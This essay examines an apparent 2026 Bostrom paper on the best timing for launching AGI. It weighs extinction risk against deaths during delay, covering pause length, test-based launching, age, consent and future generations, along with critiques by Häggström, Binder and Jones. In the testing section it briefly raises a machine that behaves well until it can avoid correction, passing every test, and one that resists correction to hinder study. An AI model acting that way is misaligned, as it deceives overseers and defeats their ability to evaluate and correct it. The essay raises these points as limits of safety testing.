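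These choices hardly matter if safety research is fast, but if it is slow, the best wait can be anywhere from nothing to 29 years, depending on preferences on which reasonable people differ. Nobody knows how fast the risk is falling, or whether it is falling at all. Researchers can count how many tests a model passes, but they cannot measure the probability that a future machine will kill everyone.

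Raising the quality of later life has a limited effect on how long to wait. Even if later life were infinitely good, a person facing a 50 percent risk and 10 percent progress a year should wait about three and a half years, because waiting improves the chance of reaching it. Once later life is better, discounting can shorten the wait rather than lengthen it, since an impatient person dislikes putting off the good years. If later life is twice as good, with the same risk and progress, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

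### A pause once the machine exists

The model so far lets people launch AGI at any time. To account for the time needed to build it, Bostrom separates the years before AGI is ready from any pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can first examine the real system and use its abilities in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on.

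The best pause in these scenarios is often about 1.3 years, the length of the two fast periods. The strategy, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

The advice to pause is easier to defend than the advice to hurry. In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away, safety progress until then is 5 percent a year, and the risk starts at 50 percent. If developers can't speed up, the best plan in the model is to launch after 11.3 years, when the risk is about 16 percent. If they can have AGI immediately, the best plan is to launch after 1.3 years, at a risk of about 26 percent. With a mortality hazard of 2.5 percent, 72 percent of people alive today survive under the fast plan and 64 percent under the slow one. With death rates from the population estimates, 73 percent survive under the fast plan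 and 76 percent under the slow one. Discounting and a better quality of life could still favour speed, but the case would then depend on enjoying the benefits sooner rather than on saving more people.

The burst of safety progress is also an assumption, though a plausible one, because engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a theory of one. But a machine that resists correction might make itself harder to study, and developers who have raced to build AGI may find it hard to stop for a year while competitors catch up.

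### Deciding by tests

Developers could test the machine and launch when the results are good enough, instead of choosing a date in advance. Bostrom models this with seven equally likely levels of initial risk, from 1 to 99 percent. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the machine fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

Such tests are good at identifying very dangerous machines. Suppose a machine is equally likely to have a 5 or a 95 percent risk. If it passes one test, the chance that it has the lower risk rises from 50 to 95 percent. But if the two possible risks are 10 and 20 percent, a pass raises that chance only to 53 percent.

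Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because developers no longer hold back machines that keep passing the tests.

These gains depend on dangerous machines failing tests more often than safe ones. A machine that behaves well until it is strong enough to avoid correction could pass every test, and the results would make developers more confident when they should be less confident. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

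### Why the old should want it sooner

The best date depends heavily on age and health. The next table applies the stopping rule to people of different ages. It assumes a 1 percent annual chance of dying at age 60, doubling every eight years, and keeps k at 0.1, the initial risk at 50 percent and life after success at 1,400 years.

| Age now | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 years | 3% |
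| 40 | 19 years | 8% |
| 60 | 10 years | 19% |
| 80 | 2 years | 40% |

A 20-year-old has time to wait until the launch is nearly safe, but an 80-year-old does better by accepting a 40 percent risk of immediate death than by waiting. Someone so ill that they expect to live about a year should want a launch even at a 91 percent risk of death. These preferences are purely selfish and assume that treatments arrive with the launch rather than years later.

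Bostrom thinks poor and unhappy people should also prefer an earlier date, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, should therefore want superintelligence sooner than someone who weights everybody equally. He recognises that poor countries have younger populations, but says people there still have fewer years left on average because their lives are shorter. The comparison of Chad and Italy in the previous section suggests the opposite, at least for those two countries. Many of the world's poorest people are young enough to wait, although their living conditions may still give them a reason not to.

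People also care about others. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while the grandchildren might want an earlier one for her. Bostrom expects these effects to roughly cancel out.

He considers the view that a life is complete at around seventy and further years add little, which would make the best launch date much later. The old would then gain little from a launch, and the young would risk the years that matter most. He replies that people value late years less because those years usually bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their last year they would trade for being in excellent health. More than two thirds would trade no more than a month.

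### Would anyone accept a 97 percent risk?

When Bostrom posted the paper online, one commenter challenged the 97 percent figure by pointing to a footnote that allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would be just as good as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would find the first option monstrous, and the commenter argued that the second is even worse, because the first would leave survivors who could have children and carry on human civilisation.

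Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy if the risk were below that level, and his later models add other considerations. He also thought that killing people in a lottery might be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers were the same.

That answers the charge that he endorses the deal, but it doesn't justify using expected lifespan to decide what people should do, since the later models have the same feature at lower risks. For example, with a 50 percent initial risk and 5 percent progress a year, launching at the best time in the first timing model still carries a 32 percent risk.

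Another objection was that the launch date would keep getting later. The commenter argued that if the model gives a three-year wait today, it will give another three-year wait next year, because the people alive then will also have 40 years left. This objection fails because the stopping rule depends on the level of risk. A year of safety work lowers the risk, so the remaining wait is shorter.

Critics had a stronger case about what the model leaves out:

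- **Fates worse than death.** Machines might leave most people alive but permanently under the control of whoever owns them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a future as bad as the successful one is good. The acceptable risk of extinction then falls from 97 to 77 percent, because each such future cancels out a good one.
- **Other ways to live longer.** Better medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, and waiting would then cost less. In one scenario with a 50 percent initial risk, a collapse in ordinary death rates lengthens Bostrom's best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. He includes this as a variation but doesn't estimate how likely it is.
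- **Brain preservation.** If a successful superintelligence could revive preserved people, dying before the launch would be less of a loss. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a longer wait, but pointed out that hardly anyone signs up for it.

All three omissions favour waiting longer, but another favours launching sooner. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence could leave people alive, so the maximum tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than that of extinction.

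### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström raises a different objection, about consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. He counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI, but he found the paper shocking. He thinks a decision that might kill everyone requires the informed consent of those it puts at risk. He accepts that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

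Changing the model's numbers cannot answer this objection. A patient may refuse an operation that would raise their life expectancy, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs them even if the operation goes well. Bostrom's comparison to surgery makes the problem more obvious, because one group of people would be deciding about machine intelligence for everybody else.

Requiring majority consent would probably also delay the launch, even if people cared only about their own lifespans. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, and under the assumptions in the table of ages, a 31-year-old should want to wait about 23 years.

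Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He predicts that an ordinary person would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Nobody has run a survey on this, but his guess is believable.

If he is right, people who refuse a 1 percent risk probably care about something besides their own survival, such as their children's lives or the future of humanity. Some may dislike the idea of a world transformed by machines. If they cared only about their own lives, their refusal would mean they think a thousand years would be worth at most about 1 percent more than the life they already expect. That is hard to believe of people who accept dangerous operations to gain a few years.

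Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom told other critics that he would not argue for the correctness of this person-affecting view. He said it may be part of a more plausible view, so it is useful to work out what it implies. This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a reader who skips the assumptions could easily take the paper as advice to hurry. Häggström worries that politicians and company heads will do so.

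### Counting future generations

From an impersonal standpoint, the loss from extinction also includes the lives of everyone who would otherwise have been born. Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). A civilisation that spread through space could support an enormous number of people for billions of years. Each year of delay wastes a tiny share of that potential, while extinction wastes all of it. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

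The 2026 paper gives nearly the opposite advice because it considers the interests of different people. Bostrom already recognised this difference in his 2014 book. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of one of its chapters, states that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed" because present people may die before advanced technology can save them.

Even an impersonal view doesn't justify waiting forever, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch. If b is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the chance of a good outcome after waiting t years is e^(−bt) × (1 − p), and waiting pays until the launch risk falls to

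b/(b + k).

This is almost the same formula as Bostrom's, with the death of humanity in place of the death of a person. If b is 0.1 percent a year and k is 0.1, people should wait until the risk is about 1 percent, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50 percent. If b is 1 percent a year, they should launch when it is 9 percent, after 17 years.

One can also care about both existing and future people. Suppose the future lives that extinction would prevent count for as much, in total, as the long lives that existing people could gain. Each reduction in risk is then worth twice as much, while the deaths of existing people during the wait count the same as before. With k at 0.1 and Bostrom's mortality hazard, the best wait rises from nine and a half years to 15. If the future lives count for ten times as much as the existing people's gains, the best wait is 31 years, and if they count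 for a hundred times as much, it is 53.

Bostrom told critics that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't support giving future people no weight at all. Even moderate concern for them roughly triples the wait, so excluding them affects the answer more than most refinements in his later models.

### Growth against extinction

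In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones examines the same trade-off in terms of income. He imagines a planner who must decide how long to use AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

In a simple version of his model, the answer depends on how much money is worth to people who are already rich. Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and that people today value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Another year of AI raises all later consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing all later life. The extra year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption (10 percent divided by 1 percent).

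As people get richer, each extra dollar means less to them, so the value of life rises relative to consumption. If the benefit of extra consumption is inversely proportional to income, the value of life reaches ten years' consumption after 40 years of AI, when incomes are 55 times higher and the total chance of extinction is 33 percent. If the benefit is inversely proportional to the square of income, people should stop using AI after four and a half years, when incomes are 57 percent higher and the total risk is about 4 percent.

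For people alive today, the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on whether superintelligence can cure ageing than on how rich it could make them. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy decade could be as good as the one before. A society that mainly expects AI to make it richer should therefore accept much less risk than Bostrom's model allows. Bostrom notes that allowing AI to reduce deaths in Jones's model greatly increases the risk worth taking.

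Jones argued in 2016 that richer societies should sometimes slow growth for the sake of safety. In 2020 the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same reasoning to argue that faster growth could reduce the risk of extinction. If people spend more on safety as they get richer, it could shorten the period when they can build deadly technologies but don't yet spend enough on protecting themselves. This supports speeding up only if safety spending grows fast enough, and competing companies may not wait for that.

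### What a slowdown has to achieve

The 2026 calls to slow AI development, including Dario Amodei's in September, raise the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Suppose a launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise stop nearly all deaths immediately. About 0.8 percent of the world's population would die during a one-year delay, and an earlier launch would have saved four fifths of them on average. The delay therefore has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to prevent as many deaths among existing people as it causes. With the model's annual death rate of 2.5 percent, it would have to lower the risk by about two points.

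A slowdown could easily clear the lower bar if it gives researchers time to fix a serious fault, but not if companies just wait. Bostrom's reasoning also suggests that a year of work on the finished system may improve safety more than a year of work on weaker ones. But companies that have never slowed down together may be unable to do so when the finished system is ready and the rewards for launching first are greatest. An agreement to slow down now could be useful practice, even if it makes current models only slightly safer.

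Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could leave people worse off. Less careful developers might carry on in secret, or governments might exempt military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, progress could be dangerously sudden when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, which would be the worst result for anyone hoping that superintelligence will save their life.

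He finds it more attractive for a leading company to use its head start for extra precautions, since that needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. At the time of his paper, the leaders were only a few months ahead, which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is best in many of his scenarios. A longer pause would require competitors to agree, probably including those in both the United States and China. He suggests that the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.
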